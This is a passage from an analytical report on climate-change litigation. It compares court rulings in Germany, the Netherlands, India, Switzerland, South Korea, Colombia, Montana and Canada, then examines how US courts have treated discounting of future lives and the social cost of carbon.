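The ruling itself suggests an answer. The judges would have needed a fairly exact figure for the budget to declare the emission amounts too high, but to demand a plan they needed to find only a significant risk of harsh cuts after 2030. Even if the true budget was several gigatonnes larger than 6.7, Germany could avoid intolerable restrictions only by starting in good time. If it was smaller, the case for starting early was stronger still, so planning made sense across most of the plausible range. This defence is persuasive, but only because the judges demanded so little.

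Buser argues the opposite, that the judges demanded too little. Without an estimate of the national budget, he writes, their approach has only "symbolic value", because no court can tell whether parliament has shared the budget fairly. In his view, the judges let uncertainty widen parliament's leeway when it should have narrowed it. The climate has tipping points, thresholds beyond which an ice sheet or frozen soil changes abruptly and often permanently. Because so much is at stake, he would require the state to show that it is very likely to avoid them.

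No German law could show that alone, since Germany produces only about 2 per cent of the world's emissions. Buser's proposal therefore also needs a rule for Germany's share. He argues that a share based on population is the most lenient one compatible with the Paris Agreement's principles of fairness. Other methods usually require more of countries that industrialised early and can afford to do more. He rejects "grandfathering", which would favour the largest polluters by basing each country's share on its current emissions.

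The judges said that Article 20a prescribes no method for dividing the effort among countries, although Germany may not choose its contribution arbitrarily. Buser would leave parliament free to choose its measures and does not want judges to invent numerical targets. But a judge who picks both the temperature and the method of division has nearly set a numerical target. Buser's criticism is stronger on the burden of proof. When a mistake is irreversible and one side controls the decision, it is reasonable to ask that side to justify the risk.

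### "Others emit more"

The judges agreed that Germany, with 2 per cent of global emissions, cannot stop climate change alone. They concluded that Article 20a therefore obliges the state to seek international cooperation through negotiations and treaties, and then to carry out what states agree. If negotiations fail, Germany must still act at home.

The court gave two reasons why national cuts matter even when they are small. First, emissions from every country warm the planet in the same way, so every country has to reach climate neutrality, and German cuts contribute to that. Second, states choose their own measures under the Paris Agreement, and each has to trust that the others will do their part. A state that relies on others must not give them a reason to hold back. Germany therefore cannot excuse itself by pointing to emissions elsewhere.

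The judges cited courts in the Netherlands and New Zealand in support, as well as the American appeals court in *Juliana*, although the young plaintiffs lost that case. They offered little evidence for their point about trust, which is a claim about how governments behave. Their point about contributions is more secure, because each tonne emitted adds to warming whatever other countries do. It also fits the limited remedy, because the German parliament can set a timetable for German emissions whether or not other countries follow.

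### Stricter targets, then looser rules

Parliament soon went further than the judges, who had required only rules for the period after 2030. The planned amendment that Buser describes raised the cut for 2030 from 55 to 65 per cent, added a cut of 88 per cent for 2040 and brought neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045. Part of the cause was a stricter target for the whole European Union, which negotiators had just agreed on and which required a German cut of between 62 and 69 per cent by 2030. But the ruling also gave Parliament a reason to change the 2030 target, since a steep path after that date would have looked strange beside an unchanged one before it.

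Buser thinks that parliament thereby "trapped itself", since it would have to justify any retreat with new evidence that climate change is less dangerous. According to parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, 2026), the limits that the ruling places on lawmakers include a ban on regression, a duty to revise laws, and a need for openness when parliament changes direction.

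The ruling has not given people a way to demand particular measures. In 2022 the court turned away complaints asking for climate targets in the federal states and a speed limit on motorways. On 26 January 2026 it declined to hear a complaint from a student who said he was paying pension contributions without the prospect of equivalent benefits. Verfassungsblog's *Keine intertemporale Freiheitssicherung für den Sozialstaat* (2026) interprets that decision as a clarification of the 2021 doctrine. The pension case does seem different in kind from the 2021 climate case, because a later parliament can change pension rates but cannot undo past CO2 emissions.

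In 2021 the Constitutional Court refused to let environmental associations bring their own complaints. On 29 January 2026, however, Germany's highest administrative court held that such associations can sue for additions to the government's climate programme, and that the Act's national targets are binding (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, *Klage auf Ergänzung des Klimaschutzprogramms 2023*, 2026).

Meanwhile parliament has loosened the rules that are supposed to deliver the targets. In July 2024 it rewrote the Act's mechanism for correcting course. Baumann Rechtsanwälte (2026), lawyers for one group of complainants, argue that the new version is significantly weaker. In 2026 a new law on heating in buildings loosened the rules further. Kirchner (2026) reports in *Verfassungsklage gegen das schwarz-rote Heizungsgesetz* that four young tenants and the association Deutsche Umwelthilfe have challenged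 this law because, they say, it permits fossil-fuel heating for decades and fails both the climate and tenants.

At least four complaints from 2024 have reached the Constitutional Court, which asked the government's independent climate experts for an opinion on them. The largest, described in Greenpeace's *Zukunftsklage* (2024), has more than 54,000 co-complainants. According to the complainants' own lawyers, Rechtsanwälte Günther (2026), the government does not dispute the facts but mostly denies that it has the constitutional responsibility they allege.

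The lawyers have also told the judges that, by early 2026, the world had almost exhausted the carbon budget for even a 50 per cent chance of staying below 1.5°C. In 2021 the judges said that new findings might force parliament to set different targets. But an exhausted budget also makes their doctrine harder to apply, because a court cannot spread emissions over time when none are left to share out. The court would have to decide how far Germany may overshoot 1.5°C, or how much of the remaining budget for staying below 2°C it may use, a decision the judges mostly left to parliament in 2021.

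On 30 November 2026 the environmental association BUND and several individuals filed another complaint. It challenges the law on capturing and storing CO2, the subsidies for new gas power stations and the heating law (Jendrischik 2026, *Verfassungsbeschwerde gegen CCS-Gesetz*). Volker Quaschning, one of the complainants, also took part in the first complaint in 2018. BUND argues that carbon storage will prolong the use of fossil fuels and that people's freedom requires a rapid exit from coal, oil and gas. In 2021 the judges could fault a gap in a timetable without condemning any single measure, but this complaint asks them to rule against specific measures.

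## What have other courts ordered, and did governments comply?

The German judges let parliament decide how much the country could emit up to 2030 and faulted only the lack of a timetable for later years. Courts elsewhere have gone further in some cases and less far in others. Two set an emissions figure the government had to meet. The rest told a state to choose its own figure, ordered a plan, or struck down a law that kept officials from considering the harm from emissions.

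| Ruling | Rule the judges applied | Number | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Urgenda*, Netherlands, 2019 | A state must do at least its minimum fair share | 25% cut by 2020 | Just met, in a pandemic year |
| *Goa Foundation*, India, 2014 | Ore also belongs to later generations | 20 million tonnes a year, and 10% of sales saved | State renewed old leases, and the court cancelled them |
| *KlimaSeniorinnen*, European Court of Human Rights, 2024 | A state must quantify its emission limits and keep to them | The state chooses | New laws in force, supervision continues |
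| Climate ruling, South Korea, 2024 | A law may not push an excessive burden into the future | Parliament chooses, for 2031 to 2049 | Targets passed six months late |
| Amazon ruling, Colombia, 2018 | The state must protect the forest for young and unborn people | Zero deforestation | Deadlines missed |
| *Held*, Montana, 2024 | Residents have a right to a healthful environment | None | Officials may count emissions, but permits are hardly affected |

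### A minimum fair share

Urgenda, an environmental foundation, sued the Dutch government in 2013 together with almost 900 citizens. The Netherlands had planned to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 30 per cent from the 1990 level by 2020, but in 2011 it lowered its target to the European Union's common 20 per cent. In 2015 a court in The Hague ordered a cut of at least 25 per cent. The government appealed twice, and the Supreme Court upheld the order on 20 December 2019, leaving the government a year to comply.

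The judges began with the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights, which oblige a state to protect people from real and immediate risks. They took "immediate" to mean that a risk threatens people directly, even if the harm is decades away. They reasoned that every country adds to warming, so each has to do its part, however small. To determine the Dutch share, they looked for what scientists and governments agreed on. The IPCC had reported in 2007 that developed countries as a group would need cuts of 25 to 40 per cent by 2020 to have a reasonable chance of staying below 2°C, and governments had repeated that range at several UN climate conferences. The judges treated the bottom of the range as the least the Netherlands could do unless the government could justify doing less, and they found that it had not.

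The government objected that the range applied to a group of countries as a whole and did not set a share for any member. That is logically correct. But if a rich country with high emissions per person does less than the group's minimum, other members have to do more, and the government gave no reason why they should. This reasoning supports "at least 25 per cent" much better than it would support any exact share.

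The government also promised to catch up by 2030. The judges replied that a delay would add to total emissions and require steeper cuts later, which is close to the reasoning the German court adopted fifteen months later. Unborn people played almost no part in the Dutch ruling. Urgenda had also sued on behalf of future generations, but the appeal court saw no need to decide whether it could, because Dutch people already alive would suffer the effects of climate change within their lifetimes.

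The Netherlands narrowly complied. The government closed a coal-fired power station in Amsterdam at the end of 2019, several years early, and restricted the others. Emissions in 2020 were roughly 25 per cent below 1990 levels, but the order was only partly responsible, because the pandemic had reduced traffic, the winter had been mild, and cheap gas had displaced coal. In 2021 emissions rose again, and the reduction from 1990 fell below 25 per cent. This did not breach the order, which applied only to 2020, though a carbon budget would have counted the extra emissions.

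### Ore that a state can sell only once

India's Supreme Court set a different kind of limit, a cap on mining, in *Goa Foundation v. Union of India* on 21 April 2014. Goa, a small state on the west coast, had allowed annual iron-ore exports to pass 50 million tonnes. Mining stopped in 2012 after an official inquiry reported widespread illegality, and an environmental group, the Goa Foundation, asked the court to act. The judges held that the mining leases had expired in 2007. They capped future extraction at 20 million tonnes a year until an expert committee finished its work, choosing the low end of the range the committee had provisionally suggested. They also ordered the state to put 10 per cent of the sale proceeds into a permanent fund, for the sake of sustainable development and intergenerational equity.

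The cap protects later generations by slowing extraction, so that more ore is still in the ground in 2050, while the fund saves them some of the money from the ore that is extracted. Brown Weiss's principle of quality allows money to replace ore in this way, since it requires only that later generations inherit something no worse on balance.

Ten per cent of sales seems low by that standard. Suppose a tonne of ore sells for 50 dollars and costs 30 to dig up, transport and clean up after. The ore was worth 20 dollars, and a state that wanted to pass on an equal inheritance would save all 20. The court's rule saves five, and the other 15 go to the company, the state's current budget, or both. The rule did put money into a fund that would otherwise have been empty, and a percentage of sales is easy to check, but no one can claim that it leaves later Goans as well off as the ore would have.

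The state formally complied with the ruling but then undermined it by renewing 88 leases for the old holders, many of them just before a new federal rule would have required auctions. The Supreme Court cancelled all 88 in February 2018, and mining stopped again the next month. The first auctions of new leases were not held until the end of 2022. So for much of the time since 2014, the court's stoppages have preserved more ore than its cap has, and the fund has had few sales to draw on.

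### A duty to quantify

The European Court of Human Rights' *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* has the widest reach of these rulings because it interprets a treaty that binds 46 states. An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women complained that their country's weak climate policy exposed them to dangerous heat. The judges rejected the claims of four individual members but let the association sue. On 9 April 2024, they found that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life.

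Unborn people have no rights under the Convention, but the judges intervened partly because of them. Like the German court, the judges worried that short-term interests would win in politics, and they thought this risk strengthened the case for judicial review. They also held that a state must act at once and set intermediate targets on the way to carbon neutrality, so that future generations would not bear a disproportionate burden.

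The judges' treatment of state leeway is the most useful part for other fields. States have reduced leeway over whether to fight climate change and what aims they set, but wide leeway over means, such as whether to tax petrol or subsidise trains. In effect, judges will check a state's aims and timetable but not its choice of measures.

To pass the check, a state should do five things:

- set a date for carbon neutrality and a carbon budget up to that date, or an equivalent measure;
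- set intermediate targets and pathways;
- show that it is meeting them;
- keep them up to date with the best available evidence;
- act in good time and consistently.

The judges look at the whole, so a failure on one point alone does not necessarily violate the Convention.

According to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland*, a case summary by an intergovernmental body that works on democracy, the European Court of Human Rights found "critical gaps" in Swiss law, including the lack of any quantified limit on national emissions, and noted that Switzerland had missed its earlier targets. The Swiss government had argued that no accepted method exists for calculating a national carbon budget, but the judges pointed out that Germany's constitutional court had already rejected that argument. They also cited an estimate that an equal share per person would leave Switzerland with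 0.44 gigatonnes of CO2, which it would use up around 2034 even with its planned cuts.

The Court did not order Switzerland to adopt that figure or any other. The Committee of Ministers, through which the Council of Europe's member governments supervise the Court's judgments, has had to negotiate at length with Switzerland over what compliance would mean. In August 2024 the Swiss government said its policy already met the requirements, and it rejected wider access to court for associations.

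In March 2025 the committee asked Switzerland to show that its method "relies on a quantification" (Council of Europe, *H46-30 Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*, 2025). Six months later the committee was largely satisfied on that point, noting that Switzerland had quantified, by a method of its choice, the future emissions that its measures and timeline would produce (Council of Europe, *H46-37 Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*, 2025).

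Switzerland did this calculation backwards, by adding up the emissions its planned measures would produce. The German budget was derived from a warming limit, so the judges could test planned emissions against it. The Swiss total makes later backsliding easier to spot, but it can't be used to tell whether the plan itself is too weak. The 2024 judgment allows an "equivalent" to a budget, but the Swiss total hardly seems equivalent when nobody compares it with anything.

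The committee also "strongly welcomed" the laws that Switzerland had adopted "following the Court's judgment", but International IDEA points out that the main acts predate the judgment. Parliament passed the revised CO2 Act three weeks before the ruling and the electricity act the previous September, and both took effect in January 2025. Switzerland would probably have had most of this legislation without the ruling.

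The remaining issue was whether Switzerland would create an independent body to check the policy, which the committee had invited it to consider. On 30 September 2026 the government replied that it would not. *Death by a Thousand Cuts* (Boillet and Blattner, 2026) describes the refusal as part of a pattern of resistance since the judgment.

On 4 December 2026 the committee kept the case open. According to Corriere del Ticino's *Il Consiglio d'Europa sollecita Berna dopo la condanna della CEDU* (2026), it saw "certain risks" that Switzerland would not fully reach its 2030 targets and asked how the government planned to meet them. It welcomed an external review of Swiss climate policy that the government had commissioned, asked for details of how existing bodies would provide effective control, and set the next examination for December 2027 at the latest. In Greenpeace Schweiz's *KlimaSeniorinnen-Urteil*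 (2026), the association and its supporters count this as the third review to find that Switzerland had not carried out the judgment. They have also submitted their own method for calculating a fair budget for 1.5°C. The committee can keep asking, but it cannot make Swiss voters or parliament accept a stricter law.

### South Korea's missing years

South Korea's Constitutional Court ruled on a gap much like the German one. The country's climate act set a target for 2030 and a goal of carbon neutrality in 2050, but no targets for the years between. About 255 claimants brought four cases, which the court joined, and they included a boy who was a foetus when his case began. On 29 August 2024 the judges unanimously held that the lack of targets for 2031 to 2049 gave too little protection to people's right to a healthy environment, because it could shift an excessive burden to the future. They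 gave parliament until the end of February 2026 to fill the gap.

The court upheld the 2030 target, a cut of 40 per cent from 2018. Five of the nine judges objected that the government had compared gross emissions in 2018 with net emissions in 2030, which made the cut look larger than it was. The court needs six votes to declare a measure unconstitutional, so the method stood.

Parliament missed the deadline. The climate minister blamed a lack of agreement between the parties and between ministries, as 김 (2026), in *김성환 기후장관 “탄소중립법 개정, 가장 강력한 감축 목표치 제안돼야”*, reported in June. The amendment passed on 26 August 2026, almost exactly two years after the ruling. It gives each target year a range, measured against 2018 emissions:

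| Year | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 53% | 61% |
| 2040 | 69% | 80% |
| 2045 | 84% | 90% |

The lower bound follows a straight line to zero in 2050, and the upper bound requires larger cuts early. Because CO2 accumulates, the gap between them is larger than it looks. If emissions fall evenly between the target years and reach zero in 2050, the lower path lets South Korea emit about three and a half times its 2018 total between 2035 and 2050, and the upper path allows about two and a half times.

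The main rules, including the emissions trading scheme, are tied to the lower bound, according to *탄소감축 경로 법에 명시됐지만… 부담은 미래세대에* (2026), a report in the Korean news weekly 한겨레21. Companies will therefore have to meet the lower bound, while the upper bound is closer to an aspiration. Campaigners called the upper bound a deception. Parliament had consulted a citizens' panel beforehand, and 77.9 per cent of its members chose the early path, as did 75 per cent of a separate panel representing future generations.

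They have a point about the upper bound, but it is less clear whether the law defies the ruling. The judges objected to the lack of any figures and warned against leaving too much of the burden to the future. A straight-line reduction spreads the percentage points evenly over the years. It treats people unequally only if the last cuts, in steel or cement for example, cost far more than the first, or if total emissions matter more than the pace of cuts. Both are likely. But the court did not say how to measure an excessive burden, so parliament was free to choose the measure that suited it.

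### Orders to plan, and a rule struck down

Colombia's Supreme Court issued the boldest orders of the six. Twenty-five children and young adults, helped by the legal organisation Dejusticia, had argued that deforestation in the Amazon threatened their rights to life, health and a healthy environment. On 5 April 2018 the court agreed, citing the interests of people not yet born, and declared the Colombian Amazon itself a holder of rights. It gave the government four months to produce a plan against deforestation and five months to draw up an "intergenerational pact" with the claimants, scientists and affected communities. It also ordered towns in the region to revise their land-use plans. The aim was zero deforestation, close to the government's earlier promise of zero net deforestation in the Amazon by 2020.

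Officials held workshops and drafted documents, but the deadlines passed without a finished pact, and Dejusticia complained to the courts that the government was not complying. Colombia lost about 197,000 hectares of forest in 2018, the year of the ruling, and more than 170,000 in 2021. Annual losses fell to about 79,000 hectares in 2023, then rose to around 113,000 in 2024. Observers attributed much of the fall to the new government's dealings with local communities and to an armed group that had banned tree-cutting in the areas it controlled. If an armed group could do more to protect the forest than the country's highest court, the problem was the state's weak control of the territory, which no wording of the order could have fixed.

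The judges in *Held v. Montana* ordered much less. Montana's constitution requires the state and each person to maintain and improve "a clean and healthful environment" for present and future generations, but state law forbade officials to consider greenhouse gases when they reviewed the environmental effects of a mine or power plant. Sixteen young residents sued, won at trial in 2023, and won again 6–1 in the Montana Supreme Court on 18 December 2024.

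*Held* succeeded where *Juliana* failed largely because of the remedy. The young Montanans asked judges to strike down a statute, which courts do routinely, rather than to supervise an energy system for decades. The ruling took effect without any cooperation from the state, but it only allowed officials to examine emissions. In 2025 the legislature amended the review law and kept it purely procedural, so an agency that adds up a coal mine's emissions still may not use the review to refuse the permit. Requiring officials to consider a factor has this weakness even when a strong constitution backs the requirement.

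The six cases suggest that compliance depends on how much a government has to do and whether anyone can check it. The Dutch order gave one government one figure to meet by one date, and the government met it. Colombia's order required hundreds of officials, loggers and ranchers to change their behaviour at once. Six cases are too few to prove the pattern, and the Netherlands was also lucky, but the German and Korean cases fit it. Their parliaments set the missing targets, and the argument moved to whether those targets were strong enough and would be met.

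### The world court and the trial in Vancouver

In July 2025, the International Court of Justice unanimously issued a climate opinion requested by the UN General Assembly. The court described intergenerational equity as an expression of the idea that present generations hold the world in trust and must pass on dignified living conditions. States must give due regard to the interests of future generations when they choose and carry out climate policies. However, the principle is a guide to interpretation and creates no separate duty.

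Other parts of the opinion may do more for future generations. The judges treated 1.5°C as the limit that states have agreed to pursue, and held that a state's climate pledge must reflect its highest possible ambition, which limits the state's discretion. The opinion is advisory and sets no figure for any country, but other bodies have begun to rely on it. When the Council of Europe's committee reviewed Switzerland two months later, it cited the opinion as evidence of a growing international consensus.

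A Canadian court will soon have to decide how much of this reasoning it accepts. According to the Climate Litigation Database, the fifteen children and teenagers who filed *La Rose v. His Majesty the King* in 2019 claim that climate change already harms them and will disproportionately affect children and future generations. A judge dismissed the case in 2020, but an appeal court let part of it go ahead, and the trial opened in Vancouver on 26 October 2026.

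The claimants are challenging Canada's climate act and its 2030 plan under the right to life, liberty and security of the person. They want a declaration and an order for a science-based "climate recovery plan", which is similar to the request that defeated *Juliana*. *Youth Climate Activists In Canada Are Putting Their Federal Government On Trial* (Drugmand, 2026) reports the government's arguments from the first day. Its lawyer argued that the constitutional charter "was never intended to solve existential crises", that the climate act is purely procedural and does not oblige the government to meet its targets, and that Canada cannot secure a safe climate alone. Justice Simon Fothergill asked "At all?" when she added that the government had not inflicted the harms.

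Dutch and German judges have rejected the argument that one country cannot solve the problem alone. The argument about procedure is newer and perhaps stronger, because a Canadian court would have to find that the charter obliges the state to act, whereas most earlier rulings under it told the state to stop doing something. Canada is far from its 2030 target of a 40 to 45 per cent cut in emissions, and the current government has scrapped or weakened many of the measures in the plan. Witness testimony ended after four weeks. Klein (2026), in *La Rose v His Majesty the King*, expects closing arguments in February 2027 and a decision later that year.

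### The cases that fail

Famous victories are not typical of climate cases. The Canada Climate Law Initiative's *Global trends in climate change litigation* (2026) summarises the yearly review by the Grantham Research Institute at the London School of Economics, which counts 249 new climate cases in 2025 and more than 3,600 since 1986, in 62 countries. Very few of these cases led to rulings that divide a burden between generations. Most of the others concern permits, disclosure, advertising or the procedures of a particular agency.

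Some climate suits oppose climate policy, and *Global Trends in Climate Change Litigation* (Setzer and Higham, 2026) treats these suits and the shrinking room for civil society and courts as a separate trend. Many other cases only defend existing climate rules or funding. Such cases made up around 20 per cent of American climate cases filed in 2025, up from 13 per cent during the first Trump administration (Grantham Research Institute, 2026).

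The institute's 2023 edition found that more than half of the decided cases had ended in a way that favoured climate action. That figure counts a refused permit for one gas well alongside an order to a whole country. Campaigners also pick the countries, courts and claimants that give them the best chance, so a government sued at random would probably win far more often.

Many suits that challenge a state's climate policy as a whole have failed. On the day of the *KlimaSeniorinnen* judgment, the same judges rejected a case that six young Portuguese people had brought against 33 states, because they had not first gone to the courts in Portugal and were outside the jurisdiction of the other 32 states. In 2021 the European Union's highest court rejected a suit by families from several countries over the Union's 2030 target. It held that they were not individually concerned under EU law because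 climate change affects everyone, even if it affected them in different ways. An Australian court held in 2021 that a minister owed children a duty of care when she approved a coal mine, but an appeal court reversed the decision in 2022.

These courts rarely doubted the science but disagreed about who should decide climate policy. In July 2025, in a case brought by two elders from the Torres Strait Islands, which the rising sea is already flooding, an Australian federal judge found that the government had paid little or no regard to the best available science when it set its earlier emissions targets. He still dismissed the claim, because the law of negligence gave him no power to judge a matter of high government policy.

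## May a government discount the future, or stop counting it after a date?

Judges who leave climate targets to governments sometimes still check the arithmetic behind a policy. An official who sets a pollution limit has to compare costs that companies pay this year with illnesses and floods that come decades later. Many officials do this with a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which they reduce future costs and benefits. American presidents of both parties have required such comparisons for major regulations since the early 1980s, so most rulings on this arithmetic are American.

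The formula is compound interest run backwards:

present value = future value / (1 + r)^t

Here r is the yearly rate and t is the number of years. At 3 per cent, a bill of $100 that falls due in a year counts as about $97 today, and the same bill due in fifty years counts as about $23. Agencies also apply the formula to deaths. This is what a million future deaths come to at different rates:

| Yearly rate | If they happen in 50 years | If they happen in 200 years |
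|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 951,000 | 819,000 |
| 2% | 372,000 | 19,000 |
| 3% | 228,000 | 2,700 |
| 7% | 34,000 | 1 |

An agency that discounts at 7 per cent a year and would spend $10 million to prevent one death today should spend no more than about $13 million to prevent a million deaths in 2226. Hardly anyone would defend that result, but the reasons for discounting are stronger than it suggests.

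### Richer people, or people who count for less

Economists usually build the rate from two parts, in a formula that goes back to the mathematician Frank Ramsey's work on saving in the 1920s:

r = δ + ηg

The variable g is the yearly growth of income, and η is how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. Their product discounts a later dollar because people will probably be better off by then and value it less. Pure time preference, δ, is a discount on later welfare merely because it is later. With growth of 1.3 per cent, an η of 1.5 and no pure time preference, the discount rate is already about 2 per cent.

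The growth argument is sound for money. If incomes grow by 1.3 per cent a year, people in 200 years will be about 13 times as rich as we are, and it would be odd to tax a nurse today to give them a slightly better motorway. But the argument depends on growth. If a disaster made incomes fall every year, g would be negative, and the same formula would give later people's losses more weight than ours.

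It also works badly for deaths. A rich person loses as much by dying as a poor one, and people will pay more for safety as their incomes rise. If the money value of preventing a death rose as fast as income, it would be 13 times as high in 200 years, and the million deaths would count as about 250,000 at a 2 per cent discount rate instead of 19,000.

Pure time preference is much harder to defend between generations than within one life. Someone who would rather have a holiday this year than next is trading her own pleasures, but a government that ranks her holiday above a stranger's life in 2226 is making a trade the stranger never agreed to. Ramsey called the practice "ethically indefensible", and longtermists reject it too. The one respectable reason for it is the chance that nobody will be alive to benefit. The Stern Review, a 2006 report on climate change for the British government, set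 δ at 0.1 per cent a year to allow for this, the first rate in the table.

Circular A-4, the White House budget office's handbook for regulatory analysis, gives three reasons for discounting the future, as summarised by the Ninth Circuit in *G.B. v. USEPA* (2026): invested resources generally earn a return, each extra unit of consumption is worth less as people consume more, and people generally prefer to consume now rather than later.

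The investment argument is stronger than it first appears, but it works only if someone sets up a fund and governments leave it untouched for decades. Suppose a ministry can spend $10 million on a sea wall that will prevent $50 million of flood damage in 2100. If it invested the money at 3 per cent instead, the town would have about $90 million by then, more than enough to repair the damage. The discounting formula depends on such a fund being possible but does not require anyone to create one. India's Supreme Court, by contrast, ordered one for Goa's ore. Even if the town had a fund, it could not compensate people who drowned.

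### Lives and costs at the same rate

The fullest American ruling on discounting lives concerns asbestos, a mineral whose fibres cause cancer, often decades after a worker breathes them in. In 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned nearly all asbestos products. It estimated that the ban would cost $450 million to $800 million and save 202 lives, or 148 with discounting. Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the Fifth Circuit sent the ban back to the agency, mainly because the EPA had skipped milder measures that the statute required it to consider first. The court also raised several concerns about the agency's calculations to guide it next time.

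The judges said the EPA should discount lives as well as costs, although some commentators had argued that an agency should never discount lives. They reasoned that the EPA had to discount costs, because a delayed cost does less harm than an immediate one, and that discounting costs but not lives would skew the comparison.

If an agency discounts future costs but not future lives, a programme always looks better if it starts a year later, so the agency would never start it if it followed the calculation. The problem is real, but it is less serious for a hazard like asbestos, because each year of delay exposes another year's workers, and starting later cannot save the lives lost.

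The judges' reasoning also supports a weaker conclusion than the one they drew. Consistency requires an agency to apply the same principles to costs and benefits, but the growth argument applies far better to dollars than to deaths. An agency could therefore discount costs at 3 per cent and lives at close to zero and still explain every step. The judges never considered using different rates for the two.

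The judges had a stronger argument about the starting date. The EPA had discounted from the day a worker was exposed, as though the injury happened at once. The judges said the EPA should discount from the day of injury, which is what t means in the formula. The correction mattered a great deal because it gives any slow disease less weight than a sudden accident. If a worker breathes the fibres in 1995 and falls ill thirty years later, then at 3 per cent that illness counts for about two-fifths as much as an illness in 1995.

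The judges also thought the EPA's time horizon was unreasonably short. The agency had counted lives saved over only thirteen years, up to 2000, and described any later ones as "unquantified benefits". The judges pointed out that a twenty-year-old starting work would still be at risk more than thirty years after the calculation stopped. They left it to the agency to choose the right length.

The short horizon had let the EPA defend very expensive parts of the ban. Banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives by 2000 at a cost of $128 million to $227 million, or roughly $43 million to $76 million per life. The agency admitted that this was a lot but argued that lives saved after 2000 justified it. The judges said uncounted benefits could tip a close case but could not be a "trump card" for a rule whose counted costs far exceed its counted benefits.

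This rule is demanding for anyone who worries about the distant future, but it is fair, because the EPA could have counted the later lives and chose not to. The judges did accept that harms nobody knows how to quantify deserve some weight, but only a little, and only after the agency has made its best attempt at a number.

The ruling had lasting effects. The EPA did not ban chrysotile, the main type of asbestos still in use, until 2024, eight years after Congress removed the requirement to choose the least burdensome measure.

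### The rate, and the value of a tonne of carbon

Judges have been reluctant to choose the discount rate themselves. In *Ohio v. Department of the Interior* (1989), states and environmental groups challenged a 10 per cent rate in the rules on what polluters owe for damaged rivers, wetlands and wildlife. At that rate, a loss worth $1 million in fifty years counts as about $8,500 today. The federal appeals court in Washington allowed it, although it struck down other parts of the rules that kept compensation low.

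The Energy Department had also used a 10 per cent discount rate when it declined to set efficiency standards for household appliances. The same court sent that decision back in *NRDC v. Herrington* (1985), mainly because the department had misread the law on how much energy a standard had to save.

Judges have been less willing to let agencies leave a harm out altogether. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008), the federal road safety agency had set fuel-economy standards for light trucks. It put money values on effects such as traffic congestion and noise but none on lower CO2 emissions, because estimates of their value varied too widely. By leaving that value out, the agency had in effect set it at zero. A federal appeals court in San Francisco accepted that the estimates varied but held that the value was "certainly not zero".

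By the time of *Zero Zone v. Department of Energy* (2016), agencies could use the social cost of carbon, an estimate in dollars of the damage that one more tonne of CO2 does over the centuries it affects the climate. The Energy Department had used it to justify efficiency standards for commercial refrigerators. Manufacturers objected that the department had compared thirty years of costs with centuries of climate benefits. The appeals court in Chicago accepted the comparison because avoiding emissions during those thirty years would prevent damage long afterwards. It also let the department count benefits outside the United States.

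The asbestos and refrigerator cases both support the sensible rule that a calculation should run for as long as the decision's effects last. The calculation for the refrigerator standards did so, but the asbestos estimate stopped after thirteen years. Neither court said how heavily an agency may discount the effects it counts, and over two centuries the discount rate can matter more than the length of the calculation.

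The guidance on discount rates has changed with the presidency. Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, agencies should calculate with both 7 per cent, roughly the return on private capital, and 3 per cent, roughly what savers earn. If a rule has important effects on later generations, they may add a calculation at a lower rate above zero. In 2023 the Biden administration replaced these rates with 2 per cent, falling slowly after 2079. On 31 January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to withdraw that revision and reinstate the 2003 version. The Ninth Circuit still gave 2 per cent as the general recommendation in its 2026 opinion, citing the 2023 appendix.

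The EPA's guidelines, last revised in 2024, accept that economics alone cannot settle how to weigh the welfare of present and future generations. They also report growing support for discount rates that decline over time. The case for declining rates rests on uncertainty about which rate is right. Suppose there is an even chance that the right rate is 2 per cent and an even chance that it is 7 per cent. A million deaths in 200 years then count as either about 19,000 or about 1, which averages about 9,500. Discounting at the average of the two rates, 4.5 per cent, would instead give about 150. The single rate that gives 9,500 is about 2.4 per cent, and the equivalent rate for deaths in fifty years is about 3.2 per cent. The further ahead an agency looks, the closer the effective rate comes to the lowest rate that might be right.

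The current policy is to avoid calculating the cost of climate damage. A second Trump order, issued on his first day back in office, disbanded the working group that maintained the social cost of carbon. The budget office then told agencies not to put a money value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a law requires it, because the uncertainties are too great. The road safety agency made a similar argument in 2008. An agency that follows the advice will have to explain how leaving out the value differs from counting it as zero, which the San Francisco court rejected. Its benefit from cutting emissions will also be unquantified, and under the asbestos ruling such benefits can decide only close cases.

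### Eighteen young Californians

In December 2023, eighteen Californian children sued the EPA over climate change. A judge dismissed their complaint the following May, and they rewrote it to challenge discounting. They argued that valuing present consumption above future consumption favours adults over children, who will live through more of the climate damage, and so violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. They asked for an order forbidding the EPA to use any discount rate above zero when it values the harm from climate pollution or the benefit of reducing it (*G. B., et al. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency, et al*, Central District of California, 2025). The EPA replied that discounting allows "economically consistent comparisons" of costs and benefits at different times, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Fires Back at Youth Climate Claims Against Cost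 Benefit Tool* (2025).

They lost on standing in both courts, most recently on 9 April 2026. To show an injury from discrimination, they needed evidence that officials had adopted the policy because of its effect on children, and there is no mention of children in the guidance. The appeals judges added that children are consumers now, so a preference for present consumption favours them along with everyone else. The National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Rejects Youth Challenge to Federal Regulatory Accounting Policies* (2026) reports that the opinion cites children's jobs, restaurant meals, video games and smartphones.

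The link to wildfires and asthma failed too. It required assuming that the EPA would propose a climate rule, discount its benefits, set a weaker limit as a result, and harm these particular children by doing so. The guidance binds no one and leaves much to professional judgment. *Juliana* also ruled out a bare declaration because, as the judges put it, issuing one would only raise the question "now what?"

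Opponents of climate regulation have lost for the same reason. Groups of states led by Louisiana and Missouri sued over the Biden administration's social cost of carbon, fearing that a high figure would bring heavy regulation. Two appeals courts dismissed their cases because an estimate harms nobody until an agency uses it in a rule. A challenger has to wait for a specific regulation, as the truck and refrigerator litigants did, and show that the number affected it.

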